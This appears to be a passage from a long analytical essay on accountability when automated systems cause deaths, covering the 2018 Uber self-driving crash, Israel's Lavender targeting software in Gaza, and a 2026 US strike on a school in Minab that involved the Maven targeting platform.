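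Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so they asked another county to decide on charges. On 4 March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not adopt its report until eight months later. Polk's decision removed the conflict of interest, so the case went back to Maricopa County. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, dates the negligent homicide charge against Vasquez to 15 September 2020.

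On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the offence was an undesignated felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer said that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash had been bound to happen eventually.

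Without Polk's reasons, we can only guess why Uber was not charged. One possibility is that negligence is easier to prove when someone has broken a rule, and there were clear rules for drivers but hardly any for companies. Arizona law forbade drivers to watch television at the wheel, but it did not require a company to submit a safety plan before testing a car with someone inside. The federal guidance was voluntary.

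Uber faced some consequences. Arizona's governor suspended its testing, and the company laid off nearly 300 employees in Tempe. Wired reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. Because of the settlements, no civil jury heard Uber's managers explain their decisions in public.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator is one way people fill a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Elish posted a version of the paper in April 2016, almost two years before Herzberg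 died, so she did not devise the idea to fit this crash.

One of her main cases is Three Mile Island, the nuclear accident that Perrow had studied. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators concluded from indirect readings that there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the operators had acted on wrong information and the plant's managers had ignored problems with clogged filters.

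Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

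Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and by the time the overdoses became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when journalists and officials assign blame before anyone has investigated the design.

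Much of what happened in Tempe fits this account. Soon after the crash, the city's police chief said that Herzberg had come out of the shadows and that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the operator. When police later drove the same car along the road at night, the officer driving could see a person near the crossing point from 194 metres away. Vasquez was the only person convicted. Uber had relied on her to catch its software's mistakes, a task that people do badly, and had removed both the second operator and Volvo's braking system. The software gave her no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

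Other facts count against calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone. She had much more control than the pilots of Flight 447, who were struggling to understand what their aircraft was doing. She had a clear view of the road and could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She also knew that Uber banned phones, and streaming a show for a whole trip is different from letting one's attention drift. Elish's definition also requires the blame to protect the technology, but the NTSB criticised Uber's design in detail, and Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months.

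The idea fits the criminal case better than the crash. Vasquez deserved some blame, but her fault does not cancel Uber's. If once a week an Uber test car met a hazard its software could not handle, and operators missed one such hazard in 100, the chance of at least one miss in a year would be about 41 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵²). The operator who missed the hazard might well be at fault, but Uber could have foreseen that somebody would miss one.

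### Learning and blame

Leveson's objection to blame, that people who fear punishment may hide what they know, applies to this investigation too. US law bars lawyers from using the NTSB's reports in civil suits for damages, but Vasquez also faced possible criminal charges. Police had been investigating her for vehicular manslaughter since the day after the crash, and she spoke to the NTSB about a month later with lawyers present. She said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's records showed she had not touched it in the minutes before the crash. According to NHPR, her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging program on her work phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts. The threat of prosecution gave her a strong reason to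 be careful, though she might have been no more forthcoming without it.

Uber's discipline created the same problem. According to Wired, Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, told managers he had taken a photo at a red light on his first day alone in a car. They checked the video, saw that he had kept typing while the car drove, and fired him. Any colleague who heard about this had a reason not to report their own mistakes.

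Uber cooperated with the technical investigation and gave the NTSB its data. It then changed its software to keep an object's past positions, account for people crossing anywhere and brake without the delay. It also put a second operator back in the car and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

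Safety specialists often propose "just culture" as a compromise between learning from accidents and holding people to account for them. The psychologist James Reason popularised the idea in the 1990s. In a just culture, staff can report honest mistakes without fear of punishment, but everyone knows that some conduct will still be punished. European aviation law adopted a version in 2014 that protects people whose actions match their training and experience, but not those who commit gross negligence or wilful violations. Reason also suggested a substitution test, which is to consider whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing one person will do little to prevent another accident.

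The result of the test is mixed for Vasquez. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it rarely checked, so glancing at a phone was probably common, though streaming a whole show may not have been. Flavio Beltran, whom Uber had fired for taking a photo in a test car, told Wired that Vasquez's conduct was much worse than his own. A just culture would probably have allowed some punishment for her. Applied consistently, it would also have required scrutiny of the managers, who had cameras in every car but seldom watched the footage.

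Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, objects that no clear line separates an honest mistake from negligence, so the important question for him is who has the power to draw it. Managers may be quicker to see negligence in their staff than in themselves. Dekker favours a restorative approach, which asks who was hurt, what they need and who has a duty to provide it. This would have given Herzberg's family a larger role than either the NTSB or the criminal court did. But the approach depends on people being willing to take part, and it may not satisfy a family that wants a conviction. Just culture also has a practical limit, because a company can promise not to punish its employees but cannot promise that a prosecutor won't charge them.

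### Cases outside the field

Herzberg's death falls outside the usual territory of strategic studies and just war ethics because it involved no war or threat between states. Both fields choose cases mainly by the kind of conflict, not the kind of machine, so they can overlook evidence relevant to their own problems. Vasquez's job closely resembled that of the Patriot crews, who also watched a machine that was nearly always right and had seconds to notice when it was wrong. Just war ethicists have also long asked when someone may expose bystanders to danger for the sake of a larger goal. Uber hoped that its cars would eventually make roads safer, but Herzberg had not agreed to take part in the test.

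A more recent crash shows how an inquiry changes when the car has no operator. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its taxi had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that according to its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The federal road safety regulator and the NTSB both opened investigations. With nobody at the wheel, the regulator directly examined the software's design and asked whether the taxi had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison does not answer that question, because it covers only the braking after the child appeared, and a careful driver might already have been going more slowly.

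Removing the operator does not guarantee that the company will be blamed. Elish notes that Google attributed all but one of its test cars' early accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and she suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. In Santa Monica, blame could similarly fall on the people nearest to the taxi, who were a child and whoever had double-parked.

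## Israel's Lavender targeting system in Gaza

Lavender is a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to approve. Officially, the Israeli officers who used it had to approve a strike before anyone it marked could be attacked, unlike Rafaela Vasquez, who had to stop a machine that was already moving. Journalists revealed the program's existence in April 2024, six months into the war in Gaza. Their central charge, which belongs to just war ethics, is that the army used the software despite knowing roughly how often it picked the wrong person.

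### What the officers described

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted 240. In earlier wars in Gaza, the Israeli army had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had confirmed their identity and address. Now it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, although it did not know who most of the junior members were.

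*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about how the army identified suspected militants in Gaza. The army had trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features they shared, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's rating. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

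About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified Hamas affiliation correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B., a senior officer, described spending about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to confirm that the voice on the phone was male. Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a target came home. The air force usually struck at night, when his family was there too, and used unguided bombs on junior targets to save the more expensive guided ones. Two officers said the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. According to B., the limit later dropped to five and then rose again. For a few senior commanders it exceeded 100.

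### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement to the Guardian, they called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. A longer statement by the IDF (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026, adds that analysts may never rely on Lavender alone to identify a target. In December 2024, The Washington Post published its own investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people who knew the systems.

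| | Abraham's sources | IDF | The Washington Post's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A rating from 1 to 100 | Links between existing intelligence records | A percentage score for likely membership |
| Checks on a junior target | About 20 seconds, to confirm a male voice | An analyst's independent examination and an officer's approval | Three minutes to five hours, but at times only that the target was male |
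| Civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Up to 15 or 20 | No fixed number; a separate assessment for each strike | About 15, according to the rights group Breaking the Silence |

The denial in the first row is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the army's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranked them and applied a threshold. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture. Like the IDF, the lecturer said that people made the final decisions.

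The IDF's and the officers' accounts of checks may conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF sets out what its rules require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. The IDF has not published figures on how often analysts followed the rules. People who spoke to The Washington Post said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction but cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked with no confirmation.

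In a footnote to their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". The Washington Post investigation they cite supports this only in part. The range it reports, three minutes to five hours, suggests that 20 seconds was not the norm across the army. But one of its sources confirms that at certain times officers checked only the target's sex, as B. described. Checks probably varied a great deal between units and weeks, with some as thin as B. said. Kahn and colleagues add that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept, which is consistent with the accounts of Abraham's sources.

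### Ten per cent of 37,000

If Lavender wrongly marked 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on its list, that was 3,700 people. The number of them killed is unknown, because nobody has published how many people on the list the air force attacked. The 10 per cent rate also may not have applied to the whole list. If analysts checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, for example, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

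The moving threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that on days when officers ran short of targets, they attacked people with lower ratings, who were presumably less likely to be militants. Suppose that 20,000 people were above the threshold when analysts drew their sample, and that lowering the threshold added 17,000 more, of whom 30 per cent were not militants. The list would contain 2,000 mistakes from the first group and 5,100 from the second, an error rate of 19 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but the sample's error rate is probably least reliable for the list at its longest.

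Even with 3,700 mistakes, Lavender would have wrongly marked only about one in 600 of the non-militants among Gaza's roughly 2.3 million residents, so it would not have been a crude program. For the Patriot crews of 2003, too, non-targets far outnumbered targets, with thousands of friendly flights for every missile.

The error rate also leaves out most of the civilians in danger. In ten strikes on marked men at home, an average of one man would have been wrongly marked. With a limit of 15 bystanders per strike, the army was prepared to kill up to 150 other people in those ten strikes. Many strikes must have killed far fewer than the limit, but even at two bystanders per strike, 20 would die for each man Lavender had wrongly marked. Perfect accuracy would have spared only one household in ten.

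### Who answers for a wrongly marked man?

In the best-known argument about responsibility for such deaths, *Killer Robots* (2007), which predates Lavender, Sparrow considers a different kind of machine: an aircraft run by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. If a person did this, a court would try them for a war crime, but Sparrow argues that when an AI does it, there is a responsibility gap. The programmers designed the AI to learn and to act in ways they could not predict, so he thinks it unfair to blame them for what it did. The commander who sent the aircraft could not control its actions either, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine that does not suffer.

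Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death. An army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats them "like vermin". The bereaved are entitled to know who decided and why. Rules such as discrimination would also have no force if nobody could tell who had broken them. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, including robots and anti-personnel mines.

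Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that a warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill, even though the children partly make their own decisions, and that a general who deploys a half-competent robot is likewise responsible for the people it kills. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also looks to the military chain of command to determine who is responsible.

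For ordinary malfunctions, Simpson and Müller propose judging weapons like other engineered products, by a tolerance level, which is how reliable a product ought to be. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses under a seven-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Some products can be judged only by their results across many users. One patient hallucinating after taking a malaria drug is not enough to show that the drug is substandard, so someone has to count the side effects across all patients. The company is still responsible for the harm, since it knew the drug could cause some, but it may not deserve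 blame.

Setting the acceptable level of risk is partly a moral decision, because the people who bear the risk often don't benefit from it. Simpson and Müller think the fair distribution of risk matters more than whether someone is responsible for every death. They argue that some autonomous weapons could meet the standard, and that governments have a duty to regulate them.

Both arguments concern weapons that select their own targets, whereas a person approved the names Lavender put forward. Sparrow says human approval avoids the problem, but only for a while, because armies that automate for speed will come to see the person as a delay. In the officers' accounts, a person still gave approval but no longer exercised judgement. B. claimed to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If B. approved a strike on a man Lavender had wrongly marked, B. was following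 the procedure and did not know of the mistake.

Many people made choices, however, so this was not the gap that Sparrow had in mind. Somebody decided that a sample of several hundred was enough, somebody set the limit at 15, and one officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative. But each of them saw only part of the process. According to The Washington Post, reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander could approve a strike without knowing that it was based on a rating. Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that any such gap comes from an institution's choices and not from the technology. The evidence from Gaza supports this, because the army could have included the source of each recommendation in the reports.

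If an investigation began with whoever gave the last approval, B. might become a moral crumple zone. The main legal case about Gaza avoids that danger because it is against a state. South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice, and the case has raised a question about whether software made crucial targeting decisions. Israel says it is acting in self-defence. A ruling on the state would still not identify who chose a family's house as a target, and Sparrow thinks the family is owed that kind of answer.

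The tolerance level is more useful for identifying what went wrong. If 10 per cent was the army's tolerance level, the army built the system, used it and judged whether it was safe enough. Attacking at a lower threshold than the one analysts had tested was like driving the seven-ton truck over the bridge. The risk was also distributed very unevenly. People who use a bridge or take a malaria drug get something in return, but residents of Gaza bore the risk of being wrongly marked and had no say in it. The army could reply that they did benefit because the alternative was less accurate bombing, but that holds only if this was in fact the alternative.

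### Due care and foreseeable mistakes

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must not only avoid aiming at civilians but also try to reduce the harm they foresee, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples comes from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War. Before throwing grenades into cellars where Germans might be hiding, the soldiers shouted down in case there were civilians inside, although the warning gave any Germans a chance to attack first.

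Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, disagree with Walzer. They argue that a state owes more to its own soldiers than to foreign civilians outside its control. But this dispute has limited bearing on Lavender, because the savings that Abraham's sources described were mostly of analysts' time and expensive bombs, not soldiers' lives. One officer who defended the system said that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". Delay could also have led to soldiers' deaths, though, since a militant whom the air force left alone might later have fired on Israeli troops.

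Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while checking them for half an hour each would take 18,500 hours. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's targeting centre around the clock. If they had shared the longer checks equally, each would have spent about 62 hours on them, or about five 12-hour shifts. They had other work, and some were not analysts, but the army could have found that time over several weeks. By Walzer's standard, it should have done so if the longer checks would have caught many of the mistakes.

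This is also why "accident" is a doubtful word for the deaths of people whom Lavender wrongly marked. Safety engineers use it for a loss that is unplanned and unacceptable. The army expected about one in ten names to be wrong, though no officer knew which, and a source told Abraham that "mistakes were treated statistically". Like the soldier who shot the shepherd, the officers meant to kill the person they killed and were mistaken about who it was, so these deaths were not side effects that proportionality might excuse.

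Knowing the error rate does not by itself prove wrongdoing. Every army knows that it will sometimes attack the wrong person, and an army that measures how often is better placed to improve. But according to its own officers, the Israeli army used the measurement as a reason to stop checking, and that counts against it. Whether a mistaken attack was lawful depends heavily on what precautions were feasible, a question that arises again with the US strike on a school in Minab.

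### Compared with what?

A system can also meet its specification and still be wrong. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that learns in cities which behaviour suggests hostility, then reliably flags the same behaviour in the countryside, where it is part of ordinary civilian life. The machine works as certified, and the fault lies with the commander who treated certification as a substitute for judgement. If the army's specification for Lavender was 90 per cent accuracy, the 3,700 mistakes were within it. *Probabilities towards death*, an article on US targeting, describes a wider shift among officers from using practical judgement to expecting to solve moral problems by calculation.

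Defenders of these systems reply that they should be compared with human targeting, since people make mistakes too. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Filler takes this comparison seriously and argues that if a commander rejects a system that better distinguishes civilians from combatants in order to stay morally blameless, the commander is responsible for the deaths of the civilians it would have saved.

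The principle is sound, but nobody has published the figures needed to apply it to Lavender. The Washington Post reports that an internal audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer, but this is little evidence about Lavender. A comparison of error rates would also leave out the change in scale. The old procedure, with two independent sources and a lawyer's review, could not have produced 37,000 names. For another program, the Gospel, which finds buildings and other sites, a former chief of staff said that output rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. If officers using the old methods had picked 1,000 people with the same 10 per cent error rate, they would have made 100 mistakes, compared with 3,700 among Lavender's 37,000 names. Without Lavender, the army would probably have left most junior militants' homes alone.

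Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that finding targets faster shortens wars and so saves lives. That could be true in some wars, but the war in Gaza had already lasted 14 months when the article appeared.

A strategist would add that the investment in software may have harmed Israeli intelligence before the war began. Unit 8200, the intelligence unit behind these systems, had cut its Arabic specialists. By October 2023 about 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that this focus was a significant reason Hamas took Israel by surprise. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans to break through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Other failures contributed to the surprise, and former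 commanders who lost an internal argument have reason to stress this one. But if they are right, the unit had also weakened the human judgement that should have checked Lavender's output.

### What "accurate" measures

The IDF says that its tools make intelligence more precise. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, objects that such claims conflate whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target is someone an army may legitimately attack. Better guidance improves only the weapon's aim, so a bomb can land within a metre of where it was aimed and still kill a man who was wrongly targeted.

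Suchman wrote about US drone strikes and Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video. She built on Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, which showed how much artifice goes into proving that a missile is accurate. One of her cases is a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, where US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans. The analysts and aircrews had detailed live video, but they had already assumed that the people on the screen were a threat.

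In a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, edited by Bächle and Bareis (2025), Suchman argues that nobody can write a definition of a civilian that a program could apply. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants and leaves the rest to judgement on the spot. She also borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised US missile defence plans in the 1980s. Testers can show that software meets its specification, but only experience in realistic conditions can show whether the specification suits the situations the software will face.

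Lavender's definition of an operative was loose. One officer asked Abraham whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left, counts as an operative. B. said that when the army defined operatives more broadly, the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers, who "don't really endanger soldiers". A broad definition can also produce an impressive figure without anyone inventing data, as with the Patriot's "interceptions". If analysts confirmed 270 of 300 sampled names as Hamas, but 30 of those 270 were civil defence workers, Lavender would be 90 per cent accurate at finding people connected to Hamas and 80 per cent accurate at finding fighters.

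Suchman's argument is strongest on these borderline cases. Other errors would be errors under any definition of "militant", such as classifying a man as a militant because he has inherited a militant's old phone.

### How the errors arose

That man was the typical victim of a Lavender error, according to B., who said that most began when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The army then bombed whoever had the phone, along with their family. Checking for a male voice would catch a phone passed to the militant's wife, but not one passed to his brother. Ethicists have argued at length about whether 20 seconds is enough to respect a human life, but listening for a male voice for five minutes would have been no better at catching this error.

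Safety engineers would start from specific faults, such as one in Lavender's training data. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, so the software was trained to pick out people who communicated as they did. Another fault was in how one unit estimated the number of civilians in about 50 buildings. A soldier told The Washington Post that the unit's software counted the mobile phones in a district, divided by the usual population and showed a green light if the result was 25 per cent or less. If nobody has left a district of 1,000 people, but 500 are children without phones and half the adults' phones have flat batteries, the software counts 250 phones and shows a green light.

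Each of these faults had a plausible remedy. The army could have required recent evidence that a phone was still with its original owner, removed civil defence workers from the training data and drawn a new sample whenever officers changed the threshold. Analysts could have reported confirmed mistakes to the people who maintained the model. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, finds no sign of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. It also notes that the same processing power could have helped analysts build a more rigorous picture of each target.

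A redesign of this kind would probably have prevented many of the wrongful markings, but it would not have protected the families of men whom Lavender marked correctly. It would also have produced fewer names, and B. recalled that superiors shouted at the officers for more when targets ran low.

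## The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in the south of the country, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US military database still listed the school as a military site. This error concerned a building, whereas Lavender rated people and typically erred by marking someone who had inherited a militant's phone. Over the next nine months, Pentagon reviewers, a United Nations mission, a critic of military bureaucracy and a news magazine gave explanations that are hard to combine.

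### Two missiles

Human Rights Watch (2026) places the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the inner border of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of the naval base there. Boys had lessons on the ground floor and girls on the floor above.

Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in war, collected survivors' accounts. Staff had learned that war had begun and were calling parents to fetch their children. At about 11.16 a.m. a teacher was standing in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit the school steps. Less than a minute later a second one hit the building. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that room.

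A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council created in 2022, conducted the main official investigation to publish its results. Its staff interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions for a report that deals mostly with Iran's own abuses. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the finding that the school "was the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. Amnesty International also found direct hits on the school and on 12 structures in the compound. Weapons specialists identified a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war.

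The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made" (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

Counts of the dead differ partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. According to Airwars, Iran's state broadcaster reported 40 deaths within hours of the strike, and state media later gave a figure of 168. In April, after investigations that included DNA tests, Minab's prosecutor reduced the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026), an article on the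 UN report, gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Shalev's article on the same report also gives Airwars' count of 157, including 123 children, but credits it to "independent investigators". Airwars has a name for each of the 157. Its minimum was lower for most of this year because it adds a name from an official list only when it finds an independent source. Early accounts, such as Orenstein (2026), gave at least 165 dead and described most of the pupils as girls, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

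### Findings and leaks

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July members of Congress demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the report had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Advisers to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon has apparently still not published it.

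Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from journalists' accounts of documents that nobody outside the government can check. The New York Times reported on a preliminary inquiry. According to Human Rights Watch's summary, Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. In July CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. In September Bloomberg described an internal review that attributed the strike to a series of errors. Iran's state broadcaster PressTV relays the CNN and Bloomberg reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) and *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026). PressTV has an obvious interest in the story, but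 both articles rely on American reporting.

| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A Tomahawk hit the school, which was the point of aim | UN mission | Published finding |
| The attack "correlated" with a US strike | Admiral Cooper | Public testimony |
| Officers built the coordinates from outdated data | New York Times | Report on an unpublished inquiry |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | CNN | Press report, unconfirmed |
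| Old imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on Maven contributed | Bloomberg | Report on an unpublished review |

The third claim is the safest of the three press reports to rely on, because several news organisations reported it and it explains why precise missiles would hit a school. The fourth claim matters most legally but has the least support.

### Maven and Claude

Project Maven, the drone-video programme that Suchman criticised, began in April 2017. A single drone mission could produce hundreds of hours of footage, far more than analysts could watch. Google took the contract but gave it up in 2018, after more than 4,000 employees signed a letter against it. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, which US forces used for targeting in Iran.

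In *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker (2026) uses product demonstrations, conference talks and military training material to describe how the targeting system works. Its programs detect objects in images and combine data from radar, drones and satellites. Operators use a single screen that replaced eight or nine separate systems, and can turn a point on the map into a formal detection with three clicks. The target then moves across columns, like a task on a project management board, and the software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could attack it. An officer picks one of the options and, depending on the unit, either submits it for approval or sends it for execution.

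In exercises that began in 2020, 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the Army's stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Reports conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did in Maven. In March 2026 The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and ranked them by importance. Baker describes a far smaller role for the model, writing that Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions, and that they do not detect targets or match weapons to them. When the government blacklisted Anthropic, the Pentagon signed a replacement contract with OpenAI within hours, which suggests to Baker that no particular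 model mattered much.

The two versions overlap more than the argument about them implies, since a platform can suggest targets while a language model inside it only sorts and describes them. The Post relied on unnamed people, and Baker, who had no inside access, admits that a civilian's knowledge of Maven is limited. Neither account shows whether a language model handled the file on the school. Planners did not need a model to nominate the building, which had been on a target list for years, according to a former senior defence official who spoke to the Financial Times. If planners did ask Claude to summarise that list, its summary could have repeated the old label or flagged a problem, and the public record does not show which.

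### A list that nobody corrected

A safety engineer would start with the building's label in the Defense Intelligence Agency's database. According to Baker, the agency had not updated its information on the building since at least 2013, although Iranians had walled it off from the base and turned it into a school years before the strike. In STAMP's terms, the database was part of the process model of everyone who used it. Officers who trusted it believed that they were attacking a naval facility, and the missiles' guidance, the software and the approval procedure could all work without fault even though that belief was false.

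The review that Bloomberg described in September found a "cascade of preventable failures", including old imagery, staff cuts and too much reliance on Maven. These failures belong to different levels of the system. Old imagery is a fault in the information, staff cuts are a management decision, and overreliance is a habit that managers can encourage by removing the people who would have checked. An explanation that traced the chain of events only as far as the officer who approved the strike would miss most of these failures.

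An older case helps show how much of the Minab failure was new. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, the CIA wanted to bomb a Yugoslav supply agency in Belgrade. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. They mistakenly picked the Chinese embassy, 440 metres away, and the attack killed three Chinese journalists. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved, but the military's database of facilities did not include the new address. Baker takes this account from Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer who studied how targeting works. Lindsay found that each review had relied on the one before, so a growing number of documents repeated a single mistake and looked like independent confirmation.

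Almost the same fault occurred in 1999, before Maven existed, which counts against explaining Minab by AI alone. It also suggests that the most valuable repair would be a way for people who know that a building's use has changed to get the master record updated.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir responded with dozens of changes to the Maven platform. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and commanders have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a school and nobody tells the agency that keeps the record, the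 error will still be there for the next planner.

Adding automated warnings to Maven is an odd remedy for overreliance on it. Analysts who get used to the warnings may take the absence of one as clearance, which is the error of omission that researchers on automation bias describe. An automated check is still worth having if it uses fresh images and sources that the original record did not, because its errors can then be independent of the record's. A check based on the same old imagery would mostly repeat the error, as the reviews did in 1999. The public descriptions mention new sources, which is encouraging, but include no error rates.

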